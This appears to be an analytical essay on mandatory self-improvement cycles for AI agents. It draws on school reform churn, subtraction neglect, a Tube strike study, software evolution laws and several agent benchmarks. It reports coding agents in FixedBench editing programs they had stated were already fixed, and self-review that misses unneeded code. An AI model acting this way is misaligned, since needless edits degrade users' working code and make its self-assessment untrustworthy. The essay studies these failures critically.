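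The check is lenient. A Toyota veteran known as Oyaji Kawai says he has hardly ever rejected a suggestion, and gives the example of moving a rubbish bin so that nobody has to walk around it. Leniency does little harm there, because a moved bin affects only the people who pass it, and they can move it back. A new line in an agent's standing instructions is different because the model reads it on every task, including the many where it is irrelevant.

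### Reform churn in American schools

The job of school superintendent can have much the same effect as a formal requirement to launch reforms, though no such requirement exists. Frederick Hess, an education researcher, surveyed 57 urban US school districts between 1992 and 1995. He writes in Education Next's *Beware of Superintendents Who Push for Too Much Reform* that the districts had launched an average of 13 major reforms in three years.

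According to *Spinning Wheels*, the summary of Hess's book by its publisher, Brookings, city superintendents usually stay three years or less and are under pressure to improve schools quickly. Real improvement is hard to demonstrate in that time, so they launch reforms to show that they are doing something. Hess calls the result "policy churn" and argues that it distracts teachers and principals from the slower work of improving lessons and seldom produces lasting change.

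A superintendent may get credit for a reform without carrying it out. City Limits' review of the book describes a New York schools chancellor, Macchiarola, who became a folk hero for proposing to hold back pupils who fell behind. When he retired in 1982, he had neither funded the plan nor put it into effect, and later research found that holding pupils back made them more likely to drop out. This is like rewarding an agent for proposing a change that is never tested.

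Thirteen reforms in three years is about one every 12 weeks. A district that checked its exam results once a year would see the combined effect of about four new reforms and whatever remained of the old ones, so it couldn't tell which had helped. An agent has the same problem if it revises itself after every few tasks but needs hundreds of tasks to measure a difference. Additional cycles then change the agent further without showing whether any of the changes helped.

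Hess's evidence is limited because a count of reforms doesn't measure what pupils learned, and districts with failing schools are also the most likely to hire a reformer. The City Limits reviewer found the book "sometimes valuable but often maddeningly vague". Still, his observation that old programmes rarely go away is directly relevant to agents. He says leaders would rather champion something new than fight to close something old. Much of what he calls policy churn is therefore complexity growth, with each superintendent adding reforms to the last one's.

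### Why required changes tend to add

Politics explains part of this piling up, but people also add things when they have nothing to defend. Scientific American's *Our Brain Typically Overlooks This Brilliant Problem-Solving Strategy* describes a set of studies on this that Gabrielle Adams, Leidy Klotz and colleagues published in 2021. In one, they reviewed archived suggestions to an incoming university president. Only 11% of the 651 proposals would have removed an existing rule, practice or programme.

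Inside Higher Ed reports that 8% of the responses in the archive removed something, 70% added something and 21% did neither. This matches the 11% figure, within rounding, if that figure excludes the responses that did neither. By either count, additions outnumbered removals by at least eight to one.

An archive can't show whether people overlooked removal or considered it and preferred to add. The university might have needed more things. So Adams and colleagues gave people problems in which removal was clearly better. In one experiment, a single block held up the roof of a Lego structure. Participants earned $1 for making the roof steady and paid 10 cents for each block they added. The cheapest solution was to remove the block and let the roof rest on the base below. Of the people who were told only the cost of adding, 41% removed the block. When the instructions also mentioned that removing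 pieces was free, almost two-thirds did.

The reminder told people nothing about the problem that they couldn't have worked out themselves. Meyvis and Yoon, in *Adding is Favoured over Subtracting in Problem Solving*, conclude that people failed to consider removal but saw its value once they thought of it. Participants also removed more after practice, and less when they had to keep track of numbers on a screen at the same time. Adams tells Mather (2023) in *When Less Is More* that people often take the first decent idea that comes to mind, which is usually an addition. Removal also earns less credit, because nobody notices the words a writer has cut from a paper.

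The effect has held up fairly well. FORRT's replication database entry, *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*, lists a successful 2022 replication by Fillon and colleagues, in which participants produced 1,155 ideas that added something and 297 that took something away. In *Individual Differences in Subtractive Thinking and Creative Problem-Solving*, Martinez, Koff and George (2024) tested 252 Americans on three tasks adapted from the original studies. Participants favoured adding when they had to improve a miniature-golf course and when they worked with Lego, where only 20% described a removal. But when they had to make a grid symmetrical in as few clicks as possible, about 75% of the answers removed squares.

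In the original version of the grid task, only 20% of 91 participants removed anything. Martinez and colleagues suspect that their participants paid closer attention because a proctor was watching them over video, though knowing that the study was about creativity may also have made them look for tricks. A clear goal and some attention can therefore overcome the tendency to neglect subtraction. The mini-golf task, where anything might count as an improvement, seems much closer to an order to "improve yourself" than the grid task does.

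None of these experiments compared people who had to make a change with people who could leave things alone. They tested which changes people think of when asked for one. A quota requires a change every cycle, so if most changes are additions, they accumulate. With the 2022 proportions, 100 adopted ideas of equal size would include about 80 additions and 20 removals, a net growth of 60. The growth of agents' skill documents is better evidence on whether language models also favor adding. Either way, the Lego result suggests an easy precaution, which is to list deletion among the options. Evolver's menu lists repair, optimize and innovate, but not deletion.

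### Change and the risk of failure

Changes larger than suggestions and school reforms can threaten an organization's survival. In statistical models of 1,011 Finnish newspaper organizations over 193 years, a change immediately raised the chance that a paper still in business would soon close. It also made another change of the same type more likely. Both effects faded with time.

Organizational theorists explain the danger by separating the value of the new arrangement from the cost of getting there. A newspaper may choose a better format and still suffer, because staff have to learn new routines and rebuild relations with suppliers and advertisers while the paper keeps coming out. If that cost is highest just after a change, the interval between changes matters as much as their quality. Suppose the extra risk halves every year, and each new change sets it back to its starting level. An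 organization that changes every five years then carries, on average, 28% of the initial extra risk. One that changes every year carries 72%, and one that changes every quarter carries 92%. (The half-life is invented, but any risk that fades steadily gives the same pattern.)

The newspaper figures can't establish that change caused the failures, because troubled organizations also change more. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 papers, 200 are in trouble and change has no effect on survival. Half of the troubled papers and 10% of the healthy ones change something. Whether or not they change, 40% of the troubled papers and 5% of the healthy ones fail. As a result, 44 of the 180 papers that changed fail, or 24%, compared with 76 of the 820 that didn't, or 9%. Change appears to multiply the risk by more than two and a half, even though it has no effect. The fading of the risk has a similar explanation,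 since the weakest papers close first and leave sturdier ones behind. Statisticians can adjust for recorded signs of trouble, such as a paper's age or size, but not for unrecorded ones, such as a quarrel among the owners.

An agent's operator can avoid this problem by running the old and new versions side by side, which a newspaper's publisher cannot do.

### Improvements that look like failures at first

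The same temporary drop in performance can be an argument for patience. MIT Sloan Management Review describes a demonstration by Lillian Gilbreth, an American pioneer in the study of work. A person writes "production engineering" over and over, then has to write only every second letter. Output drops immediately, even though there is half as much to write, because the person has to think about each letter. After about ten attempts, output doubles.

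Kobayashi Kose, a Japanese cosmetics maker, had a similar experience on a larger scale after it began a quality programme built on continuous improvement in January 1977. In the first year costs rose by 7% and customer complaints by almost 25%. Three years later costs were down by 12% and complaints by 60%. Costs also rose sharply at a Massachusetts plant that introduced just-in-time production, in which parts arrive only as the line needs them, and its managers soon declared the experiment a failure. Nobody knows what would have happened there with more time, and a single firm's recovery can have many causes. But a manager who judged every change by its first month would probably have stopped both.

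This argument is weaker for agents than for people. A language model has no old habit to unlearn when someone edits its prompt, because it reads the prompt afresh in each session. If its held-out score falls after an edit by more than noise would explain, the score is unlikely to recover with time. But the people who work with the agent do have habits. A change that makes sense on its own can still slow down users who had learned how the previous version behaved, and a new version every day would give them little time to adjust.

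Some firms seem to thrive on change at a set pace. Shona Brown and Kathleen Eisenhardt (1997) compared how six computer firms developed new products. The successful firms moved from one project to the next at a regular rhythm and explored possible futures through many cheap experiments. They gave people clear responsibilities and priorities but left them freedom over the design. Patricia Klarner and Sebastian Raisch later studied European insurers and found that those that changed at a regular rhythm performed better than those that changed irregularly.

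Both findings count against the idea that change on a schedule must be wasteful. But a computer firm in the 1990s had to replace its products because competitors were replacing theirs. Its target kept moving, and MacGregor defended constant adjustment in that situation. The insurers that changed regularly did better than those that changed irregularly, but this doesn't show whether required change is better than optional change. A regular rhythm can also include long periods in which little changes, and good management could produce both the rhythm and the profits.

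### What commuters learned from a strike

The best evidence that compulsion can help comes from a strike on the London Underground, which closed 171 of its 270 stations for at least part of 5 and 6 February 2014. Many commuters had to find another way to work. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) used travel-card records to see whether these commuters went back to their old routes when the stations reopened.

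They followed 18,113 people who travelled on the Underground between 7 and 10 a.m. on every non-strike working day from 19 January to 15 February, and on at least one strike day. They identified each person's usual starting and finishing stations, then compared how much the disrupted commuters and the others changed their travel after the strike. Anything that affected everybody, such as a change in the weather, cancels out in this comparison.

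The clearest results concern commuters who had made exactly the same journey on all ten working days before the strike. On 14 February, a week after normal service resumed, the share making a different journey was 1.2 to 5.4 percentage points higher among disrupted commuters than among the others, depending on how Larcom and colleagues defined disruption. The difference was 5.4 points when they counted anyone who changed their usual journey during the strike as disrupted, and 2.6 points when they counted only people whose usual first or last station had closed.

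Larcom and colleagues prefer the higher figure because the narrower definition misses people who lost a station where they changed trains. Counting those people in the comparison group makes the effect look smaller. But the broader definition can also pick up people who were already inclined to try other routes, and they were more likely to depart from routine both during the strike and after it. Nobody chose to have their station closed, so the narrower definition's 2.6 points are the safer estimate of the effect of compulsion, though probably too low.

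People kept their new routes when the old ones were available again, and Larcom and colleagues infer from this that the new routes were better. They argue that two days is too short to form a habit, and some commuters visibly compared their options. One who had always travelled from Sydenham to Canary Wharf tried a different starting station during the strike, alternated between the two for a while afterwards, and then settled on the new one.

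Economists find this awkward, because people who travel the same way every day should already have found their best route. A similar dispute surrounds the Porter hypothesis, the claim that strict environmental rules can make firms more efficient by forcing them to rethink how they work. Its critics doubt that firms overlook such easy savings. The strike suggests that some commuters do overlook better routes. Part of the reason is the Underground map, which distorts distances so badly that the correlation between real and mapped distances is only 0.22. The strike had a stronger effect on commuters from areas where the map is more misleading.

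### Freedom to go back, feedback and room to improve

The strike forced people to try an alternative and left them free to abandon it two days later. Even on the highest estimate, about 19 in 20 of the disrupted commuters with a fixed routine made no lasting change because of it. If London had made everyone keep the route they found during the strike, those people would have been stuck with their second choice, and the gains to the few who benefited would hardly have made up for it. The equivalent for an agent is a quota on trials that lets it keep its current method afterward. The strike therefore supports requiring an agent to test an alternative from time to time, but not requiring it to adopt that alternative.

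Commuters could also judge the results themselves. By the time they reached work, they knew how long the journey had taken and how crowded the train had been, and they could repeat the comparison the next day. Toyota's workers can see whether the bin is still in the way. The superintendents in Hess's survey had no comparable feedback, and by the time a reform's effects could appear, its author had often left. MIT Sloan Management Review lists quick evaluation by people who understand the work among the common features of successful suggestion systems, along with rewards tied to the quality of ideas. An agent that grades its own edits by how sensible they sound is in a position closer to the superintendents', and a good held-out test would bring it closer to the commuters'.

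The benefit of a forced change also depends on how much room for improvement remains. The 2014 strike was the first major disruption of the network in more than three years, and roughly a quarter of London's working-age population had arrived since the previous one, so many people had never had to look for another route. The strike lengthened the average journey by about 6%, or roughly two minutes on a half-hour trip, so 100 commuters would lose 400 minutes over two mornings. If five of them each found a route that was four minutes faster (both figures are invented), they would save 20 minutes between them each morning, and the group would break even after 20 mornings. In a second strike a month later, the group would lose another 400 minutes, but most of the people with an easy improvement to find would already have found it.

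## What software records show about repeated change

Programmers usually keep every version of their code, with the date and author of each change, so researchers can follow a program through decades of edits. In *A model of large program development*, Belady and Lehman (1976) drew several "laws" of software evolution from the release records of OS/360, an IBM operating system that was then about twelve years old and had gone through more than twenty releases.

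Under Belady and Lehman's first law, a program in use keeps changing until its owners find it cheaper to freeze it and build a replacement. Under their second law, a program's entropy, meaning its lack of structure, rises over time unless someone works specifically to hold it down. They took the word from physics but used it loosely, and they had no way yet to calculate a program's entropy.

*Laws of Software Evolution Revisited* extended the list to eight laws and limited them to programs that solve problems in the real world. Such a program becomes less satisfactory if nobody adapts it. For example, a payroll program that was right last year can be wrong this year because tax rates have changed. This is a good reason to keep changing software, but according to the second law, those changes make a program more complex unless people work to prevent it.

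### The cost of change in OS/360

Belady and Lehman measured the size of OS/360 in modules, the units from which IBM's programmers built it. They measured complexity by the share of modules that programmers had to handle for each release. With R as the release number, they fitted these trends:

modules in the system = 760 + 200R

share of modules handled = 0.14 + 0.0012R²

Multiplying the two gives the number of modules handled, which shows how the work grew:

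| Release | Modules in the system | Share handled | Modules handled | Handled per net module added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,760 | 17% | 300 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2,760 | 26% | 720 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 4,760 | 62% | 2,950 | 15 |

Each release added about 200 modules, but programmers handled ten times as many modules for release 20 as for release 5. Belady and Lehman used the share of modules handled as a measure of complexity, though they admitted it was "clearly inadequate". That share depends on what IBM wanted from a release as well as on how tangled the code was. The team handled about 11 modules a day throughout, but releases came further apart, so later ones had more time to collect changes.

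Rapid growth caused more visible problems. In three releases, the system grew by more than about 400 modules. The first was so poor that IBM had to follow it with an unplanned clean-up release, and the other two missed their schedules and performed disappointingly. After the third, the system split into at least two separate systems.

Belady and Lehman also showed how upkeep can stop a program from growing at all. Suppose a team works h hours a month and needs c hours to fix an error. Its own work creates f errors per hour, and each of the program's m modules produces another d errors a month. Repairs take up all the team's time when c(fh + dm) = h, which gives a maximum size of:

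m = h(1 − cf)/(cd)

In an invented example, a team has 1,000 hours a month and each fix takes 5 hours. Each hour of work introduces 0.08 errors, and each module produces another 0.1 errors a month. The team can maintain at most 1,200 modules before errors pile up. If the program has reached that size and the owner halves the team, the limit falls to 600 modules and errors start to pile up. An operator who can spend only a few hours a week checking an agent's harness may face a similar limit.

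The laws rest on very little data. Belady and Lehman had 21 sets of observations, and Lehman later conceded that even the best case had only about twenty data points. He said he had never claimed to derive the laws statistically. Shape of Code's *Three books discuss three small data sets* (2019) counts 19 releases in the data and concludes that the much larger open-source records now available do not support the laws.

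That verdict is probably too harsh for the laws about growth. In *The Linux Kernel as a Case Study in Software Evolution*, Israeli and Feitelson examined 810 versions of Linux released over 14 years. They found support for several laws, mainly those about growth and the stability of the process. But the average complexity of a function (a named block of code that does one job) fell over time, mainly because developers added many small functions. The average can fall this way even if the most complex functions don't get any simpler.

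The second law is also difficult to refute, because whenever complexity doesn't rise, the law implies that someone did the work to prevent it. It's more useful as a reminder to plan for that work than as a prediction.

### Code decay

*Does Code Decay?* (Eick, Graves and colleagues, 2001) analysed more than fifteen years of change history from a telephone switching system. The system had about 100 million lines of source code, and over 10,000 developers had worked on it. The statistical results come from one subsystem of about 2,500 files.

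Eick and colleagues call code decayed if it is harder to change than it should be, whether this results in higher cost, delay or lower quality. A program can therefore work perfectly and still be decayed. This matters for agents because testing their current performance won't reveal that further edits have become harder.

In 1989, fewer than 2% of the subsystem's change requests involved more than one file. By 1996, more than 5% did. Developers had designed some groups of modules to be largely independent, but they increasingly had to change modules from different groups together. The subsystem's growth explains some of this, since a larger program has more files that a change might involve.

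The best model for predicting faults added up a module's past changes, giving more weight to large and recent ones. A change lost about half its weight in a year. Once the model included the size and date of each change, adding the module's length or complexity didn't improve the predictions. Eick and colleagues conclude that changes cause faults, but faults could also cause some of the changes, because faulty modules need repairs. A simple forecast that each module would keep its past share of faults did almost as well as one of their other models.

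The study found no dramatic, widespread decay. The system was a successful product, and its developers could still add features after fifteen years. Many of the changes that made the code harder to work on had also made it more valuable to customers. Under a quota, by contrast, an agent may make the code harder to work on with a change that nobody wanted.

### How much code changed

In *Use of Relative Code Churn Measures to Predict System Defect Density*, Nagappan and Ball tested whether code churn, the amount of code changed, could predict defects in Windows Server 2003. They compared the original release with its first service pack, a bundle of updates, across 2,465 compiled files and about 45 million lines of code.

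Raw counts, such as the number of lines changed, explained only 5% of the variation in defects per thousand lines, while relative measures, such as the share of lines changed, explained 81%. Nagappan and Ball then built their model from two-thirds of the files and tested it on the rest, where its predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual defect rates.

Part of the advantage may arise because relative churn and defect rate are both divided by file length. Suppose two files each have ten changed lines and one defect, but one has 1,000 lines and the other has 100,000. The smaller file has 100 times the relative churn and 100 times the defect rate. The result also covers only one product, and a service pack naturally changes code in which people have found problems.

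The share of lines changed correlated with the defect rate at 0.88, while the number of changes per changed file correlated at only 0.29. How much of the code changed seems to have mattered more than how often programmers returned to the same files. An agent's operator could therefore track what share of a skill document each cycle rewrites, since 200 changed words are 40% of a 500-word document but only 1% of a 20,000-word one.

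### Agents that extend their own code

The records so far come from human programmers. To see whether agents' code decays too, researchers need a measure they can take after every change. A common one is cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976. It counts the independent paths through a piece of code. For a simple function, this is the number of yes-or-no decisions plus one.

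A function that sets the price of a museum ticket might charge $5 if the visitor is under 12, otherwise $8 if the visitor is a member, and otherwise $10. These two decisions give it a complexity of 3, and adding a student price raises that to 4. The number of possible paths through a function can grow much faster than its complexity. For example, ten separate yes-or-no decisions in a row give a complexity of 11 but allow 1,024 combinations of answers.

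*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) used this measure to study 15 models on 36 programming problems. Each problem has three to eight specifications, called checkpoints, and there are 196 checkpoints in all. The agent writes a program for the first specification, then extends its own code to meet each later one. It never sees the hidden tests and starts each checkpoint without the earlier conversation, so it has to work from its existing code.

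In one problem, the agent first builds a search tool for Python files and later has to support JavaScript, C++ and other languages. An agent that ties its first version closely to Python then has to undo much of that work.

Orlanski and colleagues measured verbosity as the share of lines that are duplicated or match a list of wasteful patterns. Their other measure, structural erosion, shows how far complexity has collected in a few difficult functions. They give every function a "mass":

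mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of a program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. A program can grow longer without an increase in erosion if the added functions are simple.

The clearest example comes from a problem called forge, which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 extended over eight checkpoints. Its main function began with 38 lines and a complexity of 13. The function used a standard library to read the user's typed options and a short series of decisions to choose which command to run. By the last checkpoint, it had 240 lines and a complexity of 92. Its mass, by the formula, had risen from about 80 to 1,425, nearly 18-fold.

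Much of the growth was avoidable. The agent had replaced the library with its own loop, which handled seven options. Users could put either a space or an equals sign before an option's value, and the agent wrote a separate branch for each form of each option. The resulting 14 branches had nearly the same code, and one shared helper function could have replaced them. A long set of nested decisions followed, covering seven kinds of resource and the commands for each. The complexity rose at every checkpoint.

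Erosion rose in 77% of the runs, and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. Some of that increase was unavoidable because the programs had more to do by the end. The rise in erosion is better evidence of poor structure because erosion measures how complexity is distributed across the code.

It's less clear how much harm the erosion did. The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled from the first to the last, but erosion had a correlation of only 0.17 with the cost of the next checkpoint and almost none with whether the agent passed it. Code length predicted both better, with correlations of 0.50 for cost and −0.21 for passing. Eight checkpoints may be too few to show the full effect of bad structure, but the benchmark doesn't show that high erosion makes agents fail.

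No agent solved a whole problem, and the best, GPT-5.5, fully solved 14.8% of checkpoints. Stronger models have since come out, so those scores are probably out of date. Even if the newer models score higher, their code may not be better structured, because among the models tested, a higher score didn't always come with less erosion.

### Do human programmers do better?

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues sampled up to 30 commits (saved sets of changes) from each of 473 open-source Python projects. On average, the agents' code had twice the erosion and 2.3 times the verbosity of the human code. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the human projects they could assess and 77% of the agents' runs. Verbosity rose in 68% and 75.5%, respectively.

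The 53% is close to half, so the rise that Belady and Lehman expected is far from automatic. The human developers may have done the upkeep that the second law calls for, but the figures can't establish that.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The agents started with nothing and added major features at every step, while many of the human projects were mature. The human sample includes only maintained projects, so it leaves out those that people abandoned because the code had become so bad. Orlanski and colleagues also wrote some of the verbosity rules after looking at agents' bad habits, so the rules may miss habits more typical of people. These problems make the exact ratios doubtful, but they are less likely to explain the whole gap in erosion.

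### Instructions to write better code

Orlanski and colleagues tried two prompts that might prevent the decay. The "anti-slop" prompt told agents to avoid oversized functions, heavy nesting and other common faults. The "plan-first" prompt told them to plan, write a simple solution, check it and then refactor it, restructuring the code without changing what it does. The baseline prompt asked only for a working solution.

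| Model | Prompt | Checkpoints fully solved | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Baseline | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| | Anti-slop | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Baseline | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| | Plan-first | 9.7% | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.5 | Baseline | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
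| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 |

Both prompts led every model to produce cleaner code, mostly because the code started out cleaner. Quality still got worse by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. Only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt produced code that improved from start to finish. The prompts also raised the cost per checkpoint by about 12% on average.

The plan-first prompt is the closest these records come to a quota, because it requires the agent to refactor at every checkpoint, whether or not the code needs it. GPT-5.5 fully solved 16 checkpoints with this prompt instead of 29. The other two models solved six and two fewer, which could easily be chance. Refactoring may have broken working code, but the prompt also required planning and imposed style rules, so the experiment can't isolate the cause. All three models produced code with less erosion under the anti-slop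 prompt, which didn't require refactoring.

Simantika Dristi and Matthew Dwyer tested whether code still behaved the same way after language models refactored it. Orlanski and colleagues cite this work as evidence that refinement can introduce defects that ordinary tests miss. An acceptance gate that relies on such tests would let those defects through.

The evidence that refactoring helps is modest too. Eick and colleagues report only "suggestive indications" that work done purely to keep code maintainable slows its decay. Clean-up releases of OS/360 kept the system's size steady or shrank it, but IBM made at least one of them because the previous release had gone badly. Both cases support refactoring where there is a known problem, which is a narrower policy than refactoring every cycle.

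### Change on demand and change on a schedule

In nearly all these records, each change had a reason. IBM's customers bought new hardware, telephone companies wanted new services, and the agents in SlopCodeBench received new specifications. None of the studies compares a program that people changed when necessary with one that they had to change every week, so they don't measure how much extra decay a quota would cause.

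Changes made to meet a quota probably share the harms of other changes more than the benefits. A badly placed branch makes a function harder to edit whether it was added for a customer or to meet a schedule. The benefit described by the first law comes from adapting software to changes in the world, which don't follow a fixed schedule. Eick and colleagues divide changes into those that adapt a program to new needs, those that fix faults, and those that only make it easier to maintain. If an agent has no new needs to meet and no known faults to fix, it can meet the quota only with the third kind of change, unless it invents a need.

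The case for a schedule is strongest in maintenance. Belady and Lehman observed that managers find it hard to motivate people to restructure code, because the work has no immediate benefit. A regular clean-up cycle would ensure that someone at least looks for code that needs restructuring, though a duty to review would be enough for that.

Forced edits can also make more edits necessary. Belady and Lehman assumed that every change has some chance of introducing an error, so a program would need continual repair even if nothing around it changed. If one edit in five introduces a fault that needs repair, 100 scheduled edits lead to 20 repairs, then 4 repairs of those repairs, and so on, for a total of 125 edits. The log would list 25 real faults found and fixed, which could look like proof that the schedule was worthwhile.

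This evidence applies directly to a harness's control code, which is ordinary software, but not all of it applies to the parts written as text. For example, nobody can calculate the cyclomatic complexity of a skill document, though counting its "if" and "unless" clauses might give a rough idea of how complex it is.

Belady and Lehman also considered how often to release a new version. Frequent releases might help a team remove faults sooner if it also restructured the code more often and kept its knowledge of the system up to date. But a short interval gives users less time to run into faults, so the team has less information when it plans the next release. Belady and Lehman left the best interval undecided.

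## Experiments that ask models to change work that may need no change

Most of the changes in those software records had a reason. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) introduces FixedBench, a benchmark that tests what coding agents do when a change is no longer needed. It uses 200 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. For each report, the researchers applied the fix that the project's developers had accepted, then gave the report to an agent as if the bug were still there. The right response was to leave the program alone, although the agent could add tests, comments or documentation without penalty.

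The five models tested made unnecessary changes to the program in 35 to 65% of cases. The conditions made it easier to see that the bug was already fixed, because each agent could run the program and the latest entry in the change history was the fix. Stale reports are also common, since duplicates can make up to 49% of all bug reports.

Gloaguen and colleagues then varied the instructions for two of the models. The table gives the share of cases in which the agent correctly left the program alone.

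| Instructions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it, or make no changes if it is absent | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Each figure has a margin of error of four to seven points. GPT-5.4 mini clearly did worse when told to edit the code, and also when told to reproduce the bug and then fix it. Sonnet's smaller drop when told to edit is less certain. The instruction to edit is the closest FixedBench comes to a quota on adopted changes. An agent that edits a correct program when told to is arguably just obeying, as would be an agent under a quota.

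The last row adds an explicit no-change option, which helped both models a great deal. When the agents had no change history and had to set up the program themselves, the option also raised the share of cases in which they left correct programs alone, from 50.0% to 72.9% for Sonnet and from 52.5% to 85.0% for GPT-5.4 mini. It did no measurable harm on real bugs, of which Sonnet fixed 72.5% with the option and 72.0% without it.

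### Why the agents edited anyway

Telling agents to reproduce the bug before fixing it did not reliably stop them from editing programs that were already fixed, even though failing to reproduce a bug is good evidence that it is gone. The logs of Sonnet's runs help to explain why. Under these instructions, Sonnet stated in 79.5% of runs that the bug was already fixed but left the program alone in only 65.5%, so in at least 14% of runs it recognized that there was nothing to fix and edited the program anyway. When it had permission to decline, it recognized the fix about as often, in 81.0% of runs, and left the program alone in 80.5%.

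When agents received only the bug report, 87.1% of the runs that ended in an unnecessary edit included a fix for a similar problem that nobody had reported, and 47.1% included a cosmetic edit. Another model, GPT-5.4, sorted the logs into these categories. It found cosmetic edits more often than human readers did, so the 47.1% figure is probably too high.

Of the runs that correctly left the program alone, 69.2% included a new test, compared with 41.4% of the other runs. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that these agents directed their tendency to act into checking the program. A quota that counted a new test as the cycle's contribution might therefore do less damage than one that required a change to the program.

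Gloaguen and colleagues trace the action bias to training. Developers train coding agents largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and nearly all the practice tasks need a change. On such tasks an agent that leaves the code alone always fails, while an unneeded edit isn't penalized as long as the tests pass. This would explain why longer reasoning barely helped. GPT-5.4 mini left correct programs alone in 61.5% of cases at its lowest reasoning effort and 65.8% at its highest. It had scored 60.5% at the highest setting in the main experiment, so the rise is no bigger than the difference between two runs at the same setting. But the researchers didn't train a model on a different mix of tasks, so their explanation is untested. The agents may also have taken the user's word that there was a bug, and permission to decline would help with that too.

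A later study makes it less likely that the agents just write too much code. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined 7,660 successful patches by 18 newer and older models. They removed each block of a patch in turn, reran the tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed. On SWE-bench Verified, the source of FixedBench's reports, about 11% of the code blocks in an average agent patch were unneeded, compared with about 14% for human developers. A stricter check, which also covered behaviour that the tests missed, put the developers ahead by 4.5 points.

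Agents seem to be roughly as economical as people when there is a real bug to fix, and the agents in FixedBench probably mainly misjudged whether to act. The two studies used different models, and newer models may decline to act more often than those in FixedBench.

Goel and colleagues also asked models to justify every part of their own patches and drop whatever they couldn't justify. The models found only 35.5% of the unneeded code, and about a third of what they dropped was needed. An agent's review of its own proposals is therefore a weak basis for accepting them. The unneeded code it misses matters because 89% of the unneeded blocks that Goel and colleagues probed changed how the program behaved.

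### The cost of permission to decline

Gloaguen and colleagues also tested the opposite mistake. For each of 150 bug reports, they applied a failed patch from a weaker model, GPT-5 nano. The agent then had to recognize that the program was still broken and repair it.

Given only the report, Sonnet left the broken program unchanged in 70.7% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. Permission to decline raised these figures to 81.3% and 93.6%. Few attempts had succeeded without that permission. With it, Sonnet's repair rate fell from 8.7% to 6.0% and GPT-5.4 mini's from 5.3% to 2.9%, both within the margin of error. The faulty patch lowered repair rates more than the permission did. Without the patch, the two models repaired 27.3% and 24.4% of the same bugs.

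With the report alone, Sonnet edited 35% of the correct programs and 29% of the broken ones. The broken programs came from a harder set of bugs, so the comparison isn't exact, but Sonnet's decision to edit evidently had little to do with whether the program needed it. "Action bias" therefore doesn't fully describe the problem. A no-change option makes such an agent edit less often without making it much better at choosing when to edit.

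Whether permission to decline is worthwhile depends on how often something is wrong. Suppose GPT-5.4 mini handles 100 bug reports, 90 about bugs that are completely fixed and 10 about bugs that are half fixed. At its FixedBench rates, permission to decline would prevent about 25 unnecessary edits and fewer than two attempts at necessary ones. If the proportions were reversed, it would prevent about three unnecessary edits and about 15 attempts at necessary ones. An agent that reviews itself every day will mostly be in the first situation, unless its tools or tasks keep changing.

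### Reviewing an answer without knowing if it is right

FixedBench tests a single decision, which a model in a self-improvement loop has to make repeatedly. In Self-Refine, an early loop of this kind from 2023, a model writes a draft, comments on it, and rewrites it in light of the comments, repeating these steps until it meets a stopping condition. Its developers reported that the score rose from 44.0 to 67.0 on one task, which required a text to include a long list of given concepts.

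Huang, Chen and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that much of this gain came from a poor first prompt, which left out instructions that the request for feedback contained. When they put better instructions in the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

Huang and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models had corrected their own answers to arithmetic and common-sense questions. The original researchers had used the answer key to stop the correction loop as soon as the answer was right. Huang and colleagues ran the loop with and without the key. The figures are the percentage of questions each model got right.

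| Model and test | First answer | With the answer key | Without it, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

The answer key was a perfect acceptance gate because it protected every correct answer from further revision. Without the key, the models could still keep their answers, but the usefulness of that option depended on how well they judged which answers were right. GPT-3.5 kept about three-quarters of its answers to the mathematics questions, but when it changed one, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one.

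The wording of the request also affected accuracy. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, initially answered 62.0% of the mathematics questions correctly. After two rounds of review, it answered between 30.5% and 41.5% correctly, depending on which of three review prompts it received.

Compulsory review is riskier when more of the first answers are right, as with an agent that has already improved a lot. Suppose a reviewer corrects every wrong answer but spoils one right answer in 20. If 95.5% of the answers were right before the review, only 95.2% are right afterwards. A much worse reviewer, which spoils right answers at the same rate but corrects only one wrong answer in ten, would still raise a score of 20% to 27%.

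These results are old, and models have become better at noticing their own mistakes. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in models' chains of reasoning and found that a range of open models often corrected them as they continued. They conclude that the earlier literature understated this ability. Because the errors were planted, the experiment is better evidence that models can repair faulty work than that they leave sound work alone.

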